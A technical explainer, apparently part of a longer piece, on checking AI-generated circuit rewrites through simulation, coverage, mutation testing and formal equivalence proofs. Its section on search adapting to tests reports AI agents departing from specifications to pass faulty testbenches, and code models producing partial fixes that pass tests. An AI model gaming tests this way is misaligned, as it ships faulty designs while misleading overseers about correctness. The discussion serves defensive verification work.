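Even a legal choice can have surprising effects. In one of Turpin's examples, a circuit has two inputs, *i1* and *i2*. The output *o1* equals *i2* when *i1* is 1, and is X when *i1* is 0. Two of the four input pairs have *i1* = 0, and synthesis can choose 0 or 1 as the output for each, so it has four possible circuits. The smallest connects *o1* directly to *i2* and needs no gates.

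Now suppose more logic sets *o2* to 0 if *o1* is 1, and to *i2* otherwise. A Verilog simulator treats an X in an "if" statement as false, so for *i1* = 0 and *i2* = 1 it gives *o2* = 1. A test that only checks whether *o2* can be 1 will therefore pass. But in the smallest circuit, and in one of the other three, *o2* is always 0. Turpin advises engineers to treat a don't-care as a "don't-know" unless they have proved the circuit can never reach it.

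Registers without a starting value raise a similar problem for the whole circuit. Engineers leave out reset wiring to save area and reduce delay, and a circuit with *t* such registers can power up in any of 2^*t* states. Singhal, Pixley and colleagues (2016), in *Sequential optimization in the absence of global reset*, call a new circuit a safe replacement if, for any state it powers up in and any inputs that follow, the old circuit could have given the same outputs from one of its states. This is the loosest standard under which no surrounding logic can detect the change. If nothing uses a circuit's outputs for the first *n* cycles after power-up, the new circuit only has to meet the standard from then on. It isn't always safe to assume that a chip begins with a reset, though. Singhal and colleagues had seen real designs in which other logic used a circuit before its reset.

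### An accumulator with one bit fewer

Whether a rewrite is acceptable can depend on the choice of standard. For example, a circuit might start from zero and add up 256 products of signed 8-bit numbers, as each column of the first TPU's grid does. The reference design keeps the total in a 24-bit register. A rewrite keeps it in 23 bits and copies the sign bit into the 24th bit of the output.

A signed 23-bit number can hold anything from −4,194,304 to 4,194,303. The largest possible total is just outside this range:

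- The largest product is (−128) × (−128) = 16,384.
- The largest total is 256 × 16,384 = 4,194,304.

The total reaches this value only if all 512 input numbers are −128. If one of them is −127 instead, the total is 4,194,176, which fits. The lowest total, 256 × (−128) × 127 = −4,161,536, also fits. The 512 input numbers have 4,096 bits in total, so the rewrite is wrong for exactly one of 2^4096 possible inputs.

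On that input, the circuit gives −4,194,304 instead of 4,194,304. In binary, 4,194,304 is a 1 followed by 22 zeros, and a leading 1 makes a signed 23-bit number negative.

*A2Q* (Colbert, Pappalardo and Petri-Koenig, 2023) gives a general formula for the width of an accumulator. To sum *K* products of signed *N*-bit and *M*-bit numbers, the accumulator needs at least α + log₂(1 + 2^−α) + 1 bits, where α = log₂*K* + *N* + *M* − 2. For 256 products of signed 8-bit numbers, α is 8 + 8 + 8 − 2 = 22 and the formula gives about 23.0000003, so a register, which must have a whole number of bits, needs 24.

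A random test would have about a one in 10^1233 chance of finding the error, but a test that set every input to its lowest value would find it immediately.

Whether the rewrite passes depends on the standard. It fails if its outputs have to match the original's for every input. It also fails any reasonable limit on the largest error, because its one wrong answer is off by 8,388,608. But it easily passes a limit on the average error over all inputs.

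It would even pass a proof covering every input if the proof compared only the lowest 23 bits of the outputs, because those bits are always right. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EquivFusion*, report a real case in which the result of a check depended on output width. They compared a short program in PyTorch, a neural-network library, with a gate-level circuit. Both multiplied two pairs of 8-bit integers and added the products. With 8-bit outputs, the tool proved them equal. With 32-bit outputs, it found that they differed, because the circuit extended the signs of intermediate values in a way that the program did not. The 8-bit proof was correct but could not reveal this difference, since the lowest eight bits of the result depend only on the lowest eight bits of the values used to compute it. Zheng, Imperial and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification*,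 warn more generally that a design can pass the available checks without doing everything its designers intended.

An engineer could also make the 23-bit register stop at its largest value instead of wrapping around. The worst answer would then be 4,194,303, which is off by only 1 and would pass almost any tolerance. But Colbert and colleagues point out that this clipping needs extra logic and can make the result depend on the order of the additions. The extra logic could easily take up more area than removing the bit saves.

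### The condition that makes it correct

If one number in each pair is never −128, the rewrite is correct for every remaining input. The largest product is then (−128) × (−127) = 16,256, and the largest total is 4,161,536, which fits in 23 bits with 32,767 to spare.

This condition often holds in practice. To run a neural network with 8-bit integers, software first quantizes it, dividing its numbers by a scale and rounding them. In symmetric quantization, zero stays zero, and many schemes use a range that extends equally far above and below it. Google's LiteRT specification limits weights to between −127 and 127, while activations, the intermediate values the network computes as it runs, may go down to −128.

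A quantization scheme described as "symmetric" may still produce the value −128. NVIDIA's *Working with Quantized Types* calls the scheme in TensorRT, the company's software for running trained models, symmetric for both weights and activations, but the formula in NVIDIA's *Quantization Schemes* allows 8-bit values from −128 to 127. If the software chooses the scale so that the largest magnitude becomes 127, no value will be −128, but the formula also permits other scales that could produce it.

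A limit on weights does not cover attention in a language model, which multiplies activations by other activations. In LiteRT, −128 can be a very common activation because the software stores activations with an offset. In the output of softmax, the function that computes how much attention each position in a text receives, a stored −128 means zero. In a long text, 256 positions in a row could easily receive almost no attention. If the 256 numbers to be multiplied by these zeros were blank padding with the same offset, they would all be −128 too, and the circuit would receive the one input on which it fails. Once later logic removes the offsets, the result should be zero, but with the 23-bit circuit it would be −8,388,608 before scaling.

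The saved bit therefore depends on a fact about software that the circuit's designers may not control. Someone who knows the software has to confirm that it never produces a weight of −128 and that the chip will not use this circuit to multiply activations by each other. The condition also has to be recorded with the design, because a wrong constraint can let a faulty circuit pass a proof, and it has to be enforced. For example, the compiler that prepares models for the chip could reject any weight of −128 or change it to −127.

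The compiler could instead use a less restrictive rule that allows individual weights of −128 and rejects only columns in which every weight is −128. For 8-bit inputs and a 23-bit total, the bound that Colbert and colleagues derive from the weights limits the sum of the 256 weights' magnitudes to 32,767. Only a column of all −128s exceeds this, with a sum of 32,768. Colbert and colleagues also build a limit of this kind into training, so that the finished network is certain to fit a narrow accumulator.

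The rewrite also relies on the total starting from zero. This is always true in the original circuit, so engineers may not think to write it down. Suppose they later add a mode that sums 512 products by adding 256, keeping the total, and then adding 256 more. With weights between −127 and 127, the total can reach 8,323,072. This fits in the old 24-bit register, which can hold up to 8,388,607, but not in the 23-bit register.

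A mode that starts from a bias, a constant that many network layers add to each sum, could cause the same problem. LiteRT allows biases of up to 32 bits, and with the 23-bit register any starting value above 32,767 can push the total over the limit. The earlier proof would still hold for sums that start from zero, but not for either of the new modes. An engineer who adds either mode would have to know that the register's width depends on the starting value, but the code shows only a 23-bit register.

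## Simulation as the first filter

A search like AlphaEvolve's can produce thousands of candidate circuits, far more than engineers would want to prove correct individually. Engineers therefore start with simulation. A program computes what a circuit would do with chosen inputs at each clock cycle, and many faulty circuits fail within seconds.

### Choosing the inputs

A rewrite is easier to test than a new design because the reference design supplies the expected outputs. The testbench feeds the same inputs to both versions and compares the results. For the multiplier in the small MAC, the core of a testbench could look like this:

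```verilog
for (i = 0; i < 5000; i = i + 1) begin
  a = $random;
  b = $random;
  #1;
  if (new_product !== old_product)
    $display("Mismatch at %0d x %0d", a, b);
end
```

The `#1` gives both simulated circuits time to respond, and `!==` is true if the two products differ in any bit. Simulators normally start `$random` from the same seed, so this loop tests the same 5,000 pairs on every run unless an engineer changes the seed.

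In a directed test, an engineer hand-picks inputs, usually ones that seem likely to cause errors, such as zero, the largest and smallest numbers, or a "clear" signal that arrives together with a new product. A constrained-random test draws inputs at random under rules that keep them legal and make rare situations more common. An exhaustive test tries every possible input.

The chance that random tests find a fault depends on how many inputs the fault affects. If it affects a fraction *p* of inputs, *N* random tests all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*, or roughly e^(−*pN*), so a 95% chance of finding it takes about 3/*p* tests. The 15-bit product is wrong for one input pair in 65,536, so reaching that chance would take nearly 200,000 random tests. Testing all 65,536 pairs takes fewer tests and is certain to find the error.

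A single directed test with every input at its minimum catches the 23-bit accumulator's one wrong sum, which purely random tests will in practice never catch. Constrained-random tests can catch it too, but only if the rule for choosing inputs makes them all reach the minimum together often enough. If the rule makes each input −128 half the time, independently of the others, all 512 inputs will be −128 in about one of every 10^154 sums. If the rule instead sets all the inputs to the same extreme value in one of every hundred sums, the error will probably appear within a few hundred sums.

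### When a test can cover everything

The table shows how long an exhaustive test would take if a testbench could check a million input combinations per second.

| Circuit | Input combinations | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Signed 8-bit multiplier | 2^16 | Under 0.1 seconds |
| BF16 multiplier | 2^32 | About 72 minutes |
| Small MAC, one clock tick | 2^49 | About 18 years |
| 32-bit floating-point multiplier | 2^64 | Over 580,000 years |

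A team that rewrites a BF16 multiplier, as OpenAI's did, has little reason to test only a sample of the inputs, because it can simulate all of them. Doing the same for a 32-bit floating-point multiplier would take about seven months, even on a million machines.

The MAC's 49 bits are its two 8-bit inputs, the "clear" signal and the 32-bit total, which counts as an input because the next total depends on the old one. A thousand machines could finish this test in about a week. But each additional register bit doubles the number of combinations, and even a modest control circuit can have hundreds.

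### What coverage measures

When engineers can't test everything, they use coverage to see what their tests have missed. *LLM4Cov*, a project that trains language models to write tests, describes coverage as how thoroughly the tests exercise a design's logic and behaviors. The simulator can collect several kinds automatically. Line coverage is the share of code lines that ran, branch coverage is the share of "if" outcomes that occurred, and toggle coverage is the share of bits that changed in both directions. For control circuits, engineers also count how many of the possible states the circuit entered.

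All of these can reach 100% while an error remains. In the small MAC, two clock ticks, one with "clear" on and one with it off, are enough to run every line. Tests can also toggle every bit of the 15-bit product without multiplying −128 by −128. Functional coverage can expose this kind of gap. Engineers list the situations they want to see, such as "both inputs at their minimum", and the simulator reports which ones never occurred. But this works only for situations someone thought to list. *RealBench* (2025), a benchmark for AI-written Verilog, has testbenches with 100% line coverage and still adds a formal checker.

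Coverage also doesn't show whether the testbench would detect a wrong output, since a testbench could run every line of a circuit without checking any outputs. Mutation testing measures this by adding small faults to a correct design, such as an inverted comparison or a missing reset, and counting how many of the faulty versions the testbench rejects.

*GateTruth* (Bhadra, 2026) applied mutation testing, which deliberately adds faults to a circuit to see whether its testbench catches them, to RTLLM v2.0, a widely used set of circuit-writing problems. Of the 46 testbenches that could be checked, 72% caught fewer than 95% of the faults. Three caught none, and two of those accepted a circuit whose main output was inverted.

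A high mutation score is reassuring, but it only shows that a testbench catches artificial faults. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) found that language models reviewing circuit code miss real faults more often than artificial ones. Testbenches may well do the same, because a random change to working code often breaks something obvious, while a competent designer's mistake may show up only in a rare case.

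### Circuits that pass and are still wrong

*NotSoTiny* (Ghorab, Alberti-Binimelis and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest gap between passing tests and being correct. Its designs come from Tiny Tapeout, an educational program that lets hobbyists and students share space on a manufactured chip. Each of its 1,114 tasks removes one module from a design and asks a language model to write it again from the surrounding code. Each result then went through both the project's own testbench and an equivalence checker that compared the new module with the original.

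Between 95% and 97% of the valid Verilog the models generated passed the testbenches. But the best of the 11 models, Qwen3-Coder, produced a provably equivalent module in only 23.4% of tasks. It wrote valid Verilog in 86.8% of tasks. If 95–97% of that code passed the testbenches, about 28% of the passing modules were provably equivalent.

The main reason is probably that the tests checked very little. The median testbench covered about 67% of the design and contained a single assertion, a statement that stops the test if an output is wrong. Professional testbenches are much more thorough. The 2024 and 2025 models also had to guess what the missing module did, whereas a model that rewrites a circuit can read the original. Some of the modules that failed may have been harmless, differing from the original only for inputs that the rest of the design never sends. The result is therefore better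 evidence about weak tests than about how often AI rewrites fail.

*ChipArc* (Wang, Stoffelen and colleagues, 2026) gives a more recent and more realistic figure. It examined 448 AI-written circuits that had passed the official tests of CVDP, a benchmark from Nvidia, and found that 31, about 7%, were wrong. The true number is probably higher, because only 216 of the circuits had reference designs and the rest were checked by rerunning the tests with new random seeds. New tests built from the inputs that exposed the errors rejected 22 of the 31.

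In the same project, tests missed a timing error in an RSA encryption accelerator written by a language model. The circuit began a calculation when its start signal turned on for one clock tick. After finishing, it waited for the signal to turn off before it would accept another job. If a new pulse arrived during that wait, the circuit ignored it and continued to report that it was done. The official tests checked every numerical answer but always left several ticks between jobs, and a further 24 tests also missed the error. Wang and colleagues found it with a formal tool that examined every legal sequence of inputs up to a fixed length and returned a 12-step example of the error, which took eight lines to repair.

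Some code that passes simulation doesn't describe a circuit that can be built, because Verilog has features that a simulator can run but a synthesis tool can't turn into gates. *CktFormalizer* (2026) reports that 89.3% of a coding agent's SystemVerilog designs that passed simulation on the CVDP benchmark also completed synthesis, but only 57.4% did on ResBench. These failures are less dangerous than wrong outputs because they become obvious long before tapeout.

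### When the search adapts to the tests

A search that rewards small circuits can select a faulty one that passes its tests, as the 15-bit product showed. This can happen without any intent to cheat, because untested logic is the easiest to remove. A testbench that catches 95% of ordinary mistakes could therefore catch a much smaller share of the mistakes in the highest-scoring candidates.

Making correctness a strict requirement helps, because if the evaluator only subtracts points for a failed test, a circuit can make up for the failure by saving enough area. Bhadra gives a score of zero to any circuit that fails a test, but points out that this only protects against errors the tests can detect.

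There is direct evidence that AI systems designing circuits follow the tests even where the tests are wrong. *Formally-Verifiable and Human-Interpretable RTL Generation with LLM-Guided Stepwise Refinement* (2026) examined 236 problems from three benchmarks and found nine in which the testbench contradicted the written instructions, so a circuit could pass only by violating them. Without access to the official test results, MAGE, a system of several cooperating agents, passed none of the nine with the model Gemini 3.8 Flash and one with the stronger Gemini 4 Argon. With access, it passed six and eight, respectively. ACE-RTL, another system with access to the results, passed four and eight.

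Changing a design to pass a faulty test isn't necessarily dishonest, since a human engineer whose circuit kept failing might also conclude that the test reflected what the customer wanted. But the experiment shows how strongly test results can lead a design to depart from its specification, and in both systems the stronger model adapted to the faulty tests more often. An incomplete test could have a similar effect and would be harder to notice, because nothing in it would contradict the specification.

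Software offers a larger sample. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) checked 873 attempts at programming tasks from a coding model's training data. In 19.4% of them, the code passed its tests but behaved differently from the real fix in a case the bug report described. Training on such examples could teach a model that partial fixes are good work.

A search loop like AlphaEvolve's shows the model earlier candidates and their scores. If one scored high because it exploited a gap in the tests, the model could reuse the same exploit in later candidates.

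Google has described some precautions for AI-written software. In *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*, Gorantala, Tong and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to speed up programs that compute on encrypted data. They tested candidates on random inputs to reduce the risk of reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score without doing the intended task. For one of the two encryption methods, they also used a hidden set of tests. A programmer reviewed the best program before adding it to the library because, they wrote, automatically checking that it was equivalent to the original was still an unsolved research problem.

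Hiding the tests prevents the model from reading the expected answers, but the search can still adapt to the tests if they decide which candidates survive. Engineers can reduce this risk by changing the random seed in every round and by keeping some tests out of the search. If a candidate fails one of these held-back tests at the end, engineers have reason to suspect the other survivors too, because the search may have adapted to the tests it used.

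### When one model writes both the circuit and the tests

A circuit and its testbench may contain the same misunderstanding if the same language model writes both. Engineers may be tempted to work this way because writing tests is tedious, but it gives up the separation between design and verification engineers. For example, the specification of the small MAC requires the total to become zero when "clear" is on. If the model assumed in both places that "clear" instead starts a new sum with the current product, the circuit would pass every test despite being wrong.

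Some systems divide the work between agents. *DS2SC-Agent* (2026), which writes simulation models of chip components, uses one agent for the design and another for the testbench so that one conceptual error doesn't end up in both. The separation is incomplete because the testbench agent takes its expected results from a machine-written summary of the specification, and a mistake in that summary would carry over into the tests. Two agents that run on the same language model may also misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way. Zheng and colleagues warn that tests generated from a specification can share the circuit's errors of interpretation.

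For a rewrite, the reference design supplies the expected outputs, which removes much of this problem. But the model may still choose the inputs. If it drops the sixteenth bit of the product on the assumption that −128 never occurs, it may leave −128 out of the tests for the same reason. The Pentium's designers made a similar mistake about table entries they thought were unreachable.

AI-written tests can also reject a correct design. In the audit of software tasks, 61.9% of the tests that language models wrote to close gaps failed on the correct fix. Human-made benchmarks have this flaw too. *RTLReviewBench* removed six problems because the reported failures came from the simulator's behavior rather than from errors in the logic. For rewrites, engineers can guard against this by running every new test on the reference design first. If the reference fails, either the test or the reference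 is wrong.

People who write tests can also end up aiming for a score instead of better tests. Bhadra first reported that all 60 testbenches in a new collection, which AI assistants had largely drafted, caught at least 95% of the artificial faults, but the correct number was 46. One reason for the error was that the scoring program left out a list of faults that supposedly didn't change the circuit's behavior. When Bhadra ran 72 of these faults, the existing tests caught 36, so at least those 36 did change it.

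### How many errors get through

A made-up example shows why a good filter may still not be good enough. Suppose a search produces 1,000 candidate rewrites, of which 200 are wrong. The tests accept all the correct ones and catch 95% of the wrong ones:

- The tests reject 190 wrong candidates and miss 10.
- The 800 correct candidates also pass, so there are 810 survivors.
- The share of survivors that are wrong is 10/810, or about 1.2%.

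This is a large improvement on the original 20%. But if the team adopts 20 of the survivors at random, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − (800/810)^20, or about 22%. Any such error will get into the chip unless a later check finds it.

The result depends heavily on how many wrong candidates the tests catch. If they caught 99%, the chance of at least one error would fall to about 5%, while at 80% it would rise to about 62%. If 7% of the candidates that passed were wrong, as in the CVDP circuits that Wang and colleagues examined, the chance of at least one error would be about 76%. Those circuits were mostly new designs or larger changes rather than small rewrites, so 76% is probably too pessimistic for a simple optimization.

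However, a team would choose the 20 changes that save the most area or power rather than 20 at random, and a faulty circuit may save more because it leaves out something necessary. If each faulty change that passed simulation were five times as likely to be chosen as a correct one, the 22% would rise to about 70%.

Simulation is still a sensible first step because it is fast. In the RSA project, Wang and colleagues ran the quick tests on every draft and used the formal tool as the last check before accepting one. In the made-up example, the tests remove 190 faulty circuits, so the engineers can concentrate on proving that the 20 changes they want to adopt are correct.

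## Proving that two circuits compute the same function

A test shows that two circuits agree on one input, while an equivalence check proves that they agree on every input without trying them one by one. The tools that engineers already use to check synthesis results can also compare an AI-written rewrite with its reference design.

### Joining two circuits into one

The simplest proof method, combinational equivalence checking, examines only the logic between registers. The tool pairs the ports and registers of the two designs, usually by name. It then treats each register's current value as an input that can take any value, and its next value as an output to compare. For the small MAC, this gives 49 input bits and 32 output bits. If the outputs match for every possible input, and both designs start in the same state, they will match on every clock cycle. Every register must have a counterpart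 in the other design, so a rewrite that adds or removes registers usually requires other techniques.

Next, the tool joins the two designs into a single circuit called a miter. Both designs receive the same inputs. Each pair of corresponding outputs goes to an XOR gate, which outputs 1 when its two inputs differ, and an OR gate combines the results. The miter therefore outputs 1 exactly when at least one pair of outputs differs.

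Suppose the reference computes (a AND b) OR (a AND c), which takes three gates, and a search proposes two rewrites with two gates each:

| a | b | c | Reference | a AND (b OR c) | a OR (b AND c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | **1** |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **1** |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
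| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A table is enough for three inputs, but for the MAC it would have 2^49 rows, so the tool gives the miter to a SAT solver, a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true. The formula has a few short clauses for each gate. For an AND gate with inputs a and b and output p, the clauses require that if p is 1, then a is 1; if p is 1, then b is 1; and if a and b are both 1, then p is 1. One more clause requires the miter's output to be 1.

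For the faulty rewrite, the solver might return a = 1, b = 0, c = 0. On this input the reference outputs 0 and the rewrite outputs 1, which an engineer can confirm in a simulator. For the correct rewrite, the solver reports that no input makes the two circuits differ. It doesn't need to try all eight inputs, because both circuits output 0 whenever a is 0, which rules out four of them at once. On larger problems, a solver tries values for some variables and works out what follows. When it reaches a contradiction, it adds a clause that rules out other choices that would fail for the same reason.

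The solver may also run out of time or memory. *Automating Datapath Verification and Bug Correction via Equality Saturation*, a paper by Morini, Coward and colleagues from Intel and Imperial College London, reports that such inconclusive results are very common in practice. They don't prove that two circuits are equivalent. But according to *RTLREX*, WolFEx, an earlier tool for recovering RTL from netlists, reported two circuits as equivalent if it found no counterexample within its time limit.

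### Matching points inside the circuits

Equivalence checkers usually look for internal signals that the two circuits share before sending a large miter to the solver. Two versions of a circuit typically have many such signals, and finding them first can save a lot of work.

It starts by translating both designs into an and-inverter graph, which contains only two-input AND gates and inverters. For example, b OR c becomes NOT (NOT b AND NOT c). With everything in this form, the tool can immediately merge any two gates that have the same inputs. It then looks for less obvious matches by a method called sweeping, which *Datapath Combinational Equivalence Checking With Hybrid Sweeping Engines and Parallelization* (2025) describes as the most popular way to simplify a miter:

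1. The tool simulates both circuits on random inputs and groups the internal signals that had the same value every time.
2. Beginning near the inputs, it asks a solver whether two signals in a group can ever differ.
3. If they can't, it merges them. If they can, the counterexample shows that they don't belong together.
4. It moves on toward the outputs and repeats the process.

Each merge makes later proofs easier, because the solver can start from the merged point instead of the circuit's inputs. If two 10,000-gate designs differ in only one 20-gate block, nearly everything before the block merges immediately. Once the tool proves the block's outputs equal, everything after it merges too.

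In *ReVEAL*, Chen, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) measured the benefit of sweeping on 64-bit multipliers. They optimized 64 designs with a synthesis tool and compared each result with the original. The best sweeping tool proved all 64 pairs equivalent, averaging about 8 seconds per pair. Kissat, a leading general-purpose SAT solver, also proved them all, but averaged 97 seconds after one kind of optimization and 187 seconds after another.

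### Why multipliers are hard

Sweeping works poorly when the two circuits share few intermediate values, which is often the case for multipliers. A multiplier first forms partial products by combining each bit of one number with each bit of the other, which takes 4,096 AND gates for two 64-bit numbers. It then adds these up until only two rows of bits remain, and a final adder combines them. An array multiplier adds the rows one after another, while a Wallace tree works on many groups of three rows at the same time. Both give the same product, but the running total after five rows, for example, exists only in the array. A sweep would match the partial products and then find almost nothing else to match until the outputs.

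Chen and colleagues show how much this matters. They compared one optimized 64-bit array multiplier with references of different structure:

| Reference | Time to prove equivalence |
|---|---|
| Same structure | 3 seconds |
| Ladner–Fischer final adder | 33 seconds |
| Kogge–Stone final adder | 232 seconds |
| Carry-lookahead final adder | 5,083 seconds |
| Partial products added up in a different way | Mostly no result before the time limit |

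Multipliers remain hard for newer SAT solvers. *Associativity of Multiplication Is Hard for Resolution* (Liew, 2026) reports that Kissat did no better than the twenty-year-old solver MiniSat on multiplier problems from the 2025 SAT Competition. Liew also proved that part of the difficulty is unavoidable for solvers of the usual kind, which reason by resolution, a rule that derives "A or B" from the two clauses "A or x" and "B or not x". For *n*-bit numbers, any resolution proof that (*xy*)*z* always equals *x*(*yz*) takes at least 2^Ω((*n*/log *n*)^(1/4)) steps, where Ω hides a constant factor. The number of steps therefore grows faster than any power of *n*, however the solver chooses its guesses.

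The theorem covers both array and Wallace-tree multipliers, but its constants are too weak to give a useful minimum for 64 bits. It also concerns the order of two multiplications rather than two designs for the same multiplication. The simpler fact that *xy* equals *yx* has shorter proofs, with a length on the order of *n*^6 log *n*. For 32-bit numbers, *n*^6 alone is about a billion, and solvers don't find these proofs in practice.

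This is less of a problem for AI accelerators because many of their multipliers are small enough to test on every possible input. A BF16 number has an 8-bit significand, so the core of a BF16 multiplier is an 8-by-8-bit multiplier. Proofs become harder for wider formats and for circuits that add up many products, which are common in accelerators. Chen and colleagues tested only multipliers and left multiply-accumulate circuits (MACs) to future work.

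### Rewriting expressions instead of gates

An engineer can tell that a × 2 equals a + a without thinking about individual bits. Word-level rewriting gives a proof tool the same ability. It works on the numbers and operators in the RTL and applies rules such as these:

- a × 2 becomes a + a.
- a << (b + c) becomes (a << b) << c, where << shifts a number to the left.
- a × (b << c) becomes (a × b) << c.

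The rules hold only if every intermediate result has enough bits. Normally (a + b) + c equals a + (b + c), but if a is 255, b is 1 and the circuit stores a + b in 8 bits, the carry disappears and the stored sum is 0. Each rule therefore comes with a condition on the bit widths.

Applying rules in the wrong order can lead to a dead end, because replacing an expression may remove the form that a later rule needs. An e-graph avoids this by keeping every version. It groups equal expressions into classes, and each operator takes classes as its inputs instead of particular expressions. If a design has ten places with two possible versions each, the graph stores 20 alternatives but represents 2^10, or 1,024, complete designs.

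*Datapath Verification via Word-Level E-Graph Rewriting* (2023) adapted an existing RTL optimizer to apply this idea to equivalence proofs. The resulting tool, Roverify, puts the reference and the rewrite into one e-graph, applies rules to both, and looks for a path of small changes from one to the other. A commercial equivalence checker then proves each step. If every step is proven, the reference and the rewrite are equivalent. Because the checker examines each step separately, a mistake in one of Roverify's rules would cause a proof to fail.

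Verification engineers have long built such chains by hand, which can be slow because they have to understand how the two designs differ. Morini and colleagues report that Roverify generated 42 intermediate proofs on average, and up to 115. For one of Intel's multiplier circuits, the commercial checker had found no answer in 24 hours, but with Roverify's steps the proof took a quarter of a second. Another proof went from 93 seconds to 14.5, while one that was already easy became slightly slower. The measurements cover only six circuits and count only the longest of the intermediate proofs, assuming they all run at the same time.

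### Treating bits as numbers

Computer algebra is another way to avoid the SAT solver's trouble with multipliers. It treats each bit as an integer, 0 or 1, so each gate becomes a formula. For input bits *a* and *b*, AND is *ab* and XOR is *a* + *b* − 2*ab*.

A half adder adds two bits *a* and *b*. Its sum bit is *s* = *a* + *b* − 2*ab* and its carry bit is *c* = *ab*. The carry is worth twice as much as the sum bit, so the output as a number is *s* + 2*c* = *a* + *b*. The 2*ab* term cancels, and the tool can ignore the gates inside.

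A 2-bit multiplier needs only two half adders. Its inputs are the numbers *a*₀ + 2*a*₁ and *b*₀ + 2*b*₁. One half adder takes *a*₁*b*₀ and *a*₀*b*₁ and produces *s*₁ and *c*₁. The other takes *a*₁*b*₁ and *c*₁ and produces *s*₂ and *c*₂. The circuit's output as a number is then *a*₀*b*₀ + 2*s*₁ + 4*s*₂ + 8*c*₂. The tool works backward from there:

- It replaces 4*s*₂ + 8*c*₂ with 4*a*₁*b*₁ + 4*c*₁.
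- It replaces 2*s*₁ + 4*c*₁ with 2*a*₁*b*₀ + 2*a*₀*b*₁.
- This leaves *a*₀*b*₀ + 2*a*₁*b*₀ + 2*a*₀*b*₁ + 4*a*₁*b*₁, which equals (*a*₀ + 2*a*₁)(*b*₀ + 2*b*₁).

The circuit therefore multiplies correctly for all 16 inputs, and the proof involved no guessing. *Towards Verifying Nonlinear Integer Arithmetic* (2017) reports that researchers had used the same method to verify 64-bit multipliers in under ten minutes and 128-bit ones in under two hours. Daniela Kaufmann, Armin Biere and Manuel Kauers later extended the method to large, highly optimized multipliers by adding a SAT solver. AMulet2, a tool by Kaufmann and Biere, works through the multiplier column by column and substitutes a simpler final adder where it can.

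The method depends on finding the adders. If the tool expands *s* without identifying the matching *c*, the terms don't cancel, and after many layers the formula can grow to millions of terms. Synthesis tools make missed matches likely because they mix the gates of neighboring adders to save area. In Chen and colleagues' tests, AMulet2 verified only 3 of 64 optimized 64-bit multipliers within an hour, and a newer algebraic tool verified 52.

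ReVEAL combines the two approaches. A neural network predicts from the optimized circuit which kind of multiplier it came from. ReVEAL then takes an unoptimized multiplier of that kind from a library whose entries AMulet2 has already proved correct, and SAT-based tools compare the two. ReVEAL proved all 64 multipliers correct. The network's first prediction of the final adder was right only 85% of the time, but a wrong prediction can only slow the check, because the SAT-based tools still have to prove that the two circuits are equivalent.

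### Cases and C models

Engineers can also divide a proof by fixing some of the inputs. If they fix one input of an 8-bit multiplier at 5, for example, the circuit only has to compute 4*a* + *a*. One difficult proof becomes 256 easy ones, one for each value of that input, and these can run at the same time on different machines. In a floating-point adder, a natural choice is to split on the difference between the two exponents, because it determines how far the circuit has to shift one number before adding. *RTLREX* splits on control bits and leaves the other inputs free.

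When a proof is split into cases, the cases must cover every allowed input. For example, proving an 8-bit multiplier correct for each value of one input from −127 to 127 gives 255 correct proofs but leaves −128 unchecked. Tools can check coverage automatically by proving that every allowed input falls into at least one case.

The reference doesn't have to be RTL at all. Many companies write a model of each arithmetic unit in C or C++, partly because the language is convenient for software tests. The arithmetic of the small MAC takes one line:

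```c
int32_t mac(int32_t acc, int8_t a, int8_t b) { return acc + a * b; }
```

A proof tool can translate this function into logic and compare its result with the circuit's, even if the circuit takes several clock cycles. Morini and colleagues describe a standard arrangement in which one person writes the model and another writes the RTL, without consulting each other. C leaves some results undefined, such as a signed total that no longer fits in 32 bits. The Verilog version wraps around in that case, so the team has to decide which behavior it wants and write it into the C model.

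### The accumulator without its multipliers

A proof can often leave out a difficult part, as with the 23-bit accumulator. The reference adds 256 products of signed 8-bit numbers in a 24-bit register, and the rewrite uses one bit fewer, provided that no weight is −128.

The registers have different widths, so the tool can't match them one to one. But because each sum starts from zero and takes exactly 256 additions, engineers can write it out as a chain of 256 adders without registers, once with 24 bits and once with 23, and compare the two chains.

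The rewrite doesn't change the 256 multipliers, so the engineers can leave them out of the proof and treat each product as a free 16-bit input shared by both chains. If the chains agree for every combination of these inputs, they also agree for the values the multipliers produce.

Here, though, the solver finds a false counterexample, in which all 256 products are 32,767. Their total is 8,388,352, which fits in 24 bits but not in 23. No two signed 8-bit numbers have a product of 32,767, but the solver can use that value because the engineers removed the limits on the products when they cut out the multipliers.

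They can restore that fact with a separate proof. With weights from −127 to 127 and data from −128 to 127, there are 255 × 256 = 65,280 pairs, and a quick exhaustive test confirms that every product lies between −16,256 and 16,256. The engineers add this range as a constraint on the free inputs. After *k* additions, the total must lie between −16,256*k* and 16,256*k*, which a tool can prove one adder at a time. At the end of the chain the limits are ±4,161,536, which fit in 23 bits. The extra bit in the reference is therefore always a copy of the sign bit, and the two circuits agree.

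Without the condition on the weights, the solver returns a counterexample in which all 256 products are 16,384. This counterexample is real because setting every input to −128 produces those products. Engineers can check whether a counterexample is real by looking for inputs that produce the reported values and running them through the complete circuits.

Sometimes a range for each product is still not enough. The less restrictive compiler rule rejects only columns made up entirely of −128s, so each product can be as high as 16,384, and the solver again reports a failure with all 256 products at that maximum. It can't rule this case out because the ranges limit each product separately, while the rule applies to the whole column. The engineers have to add the constraint that at least one product is no higher than 16,256, which keeps the total within 23 bits.

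A false alarm costs time but does not let a faulty circuit through, whereas a range that someone assumed without proving it could.

### What language models contribute to proofs

Much of this work is choosing which signals to match, where to cut, and which intermediate circuits to try. Language models can help make these choices, while conventional tools prove equivalence.

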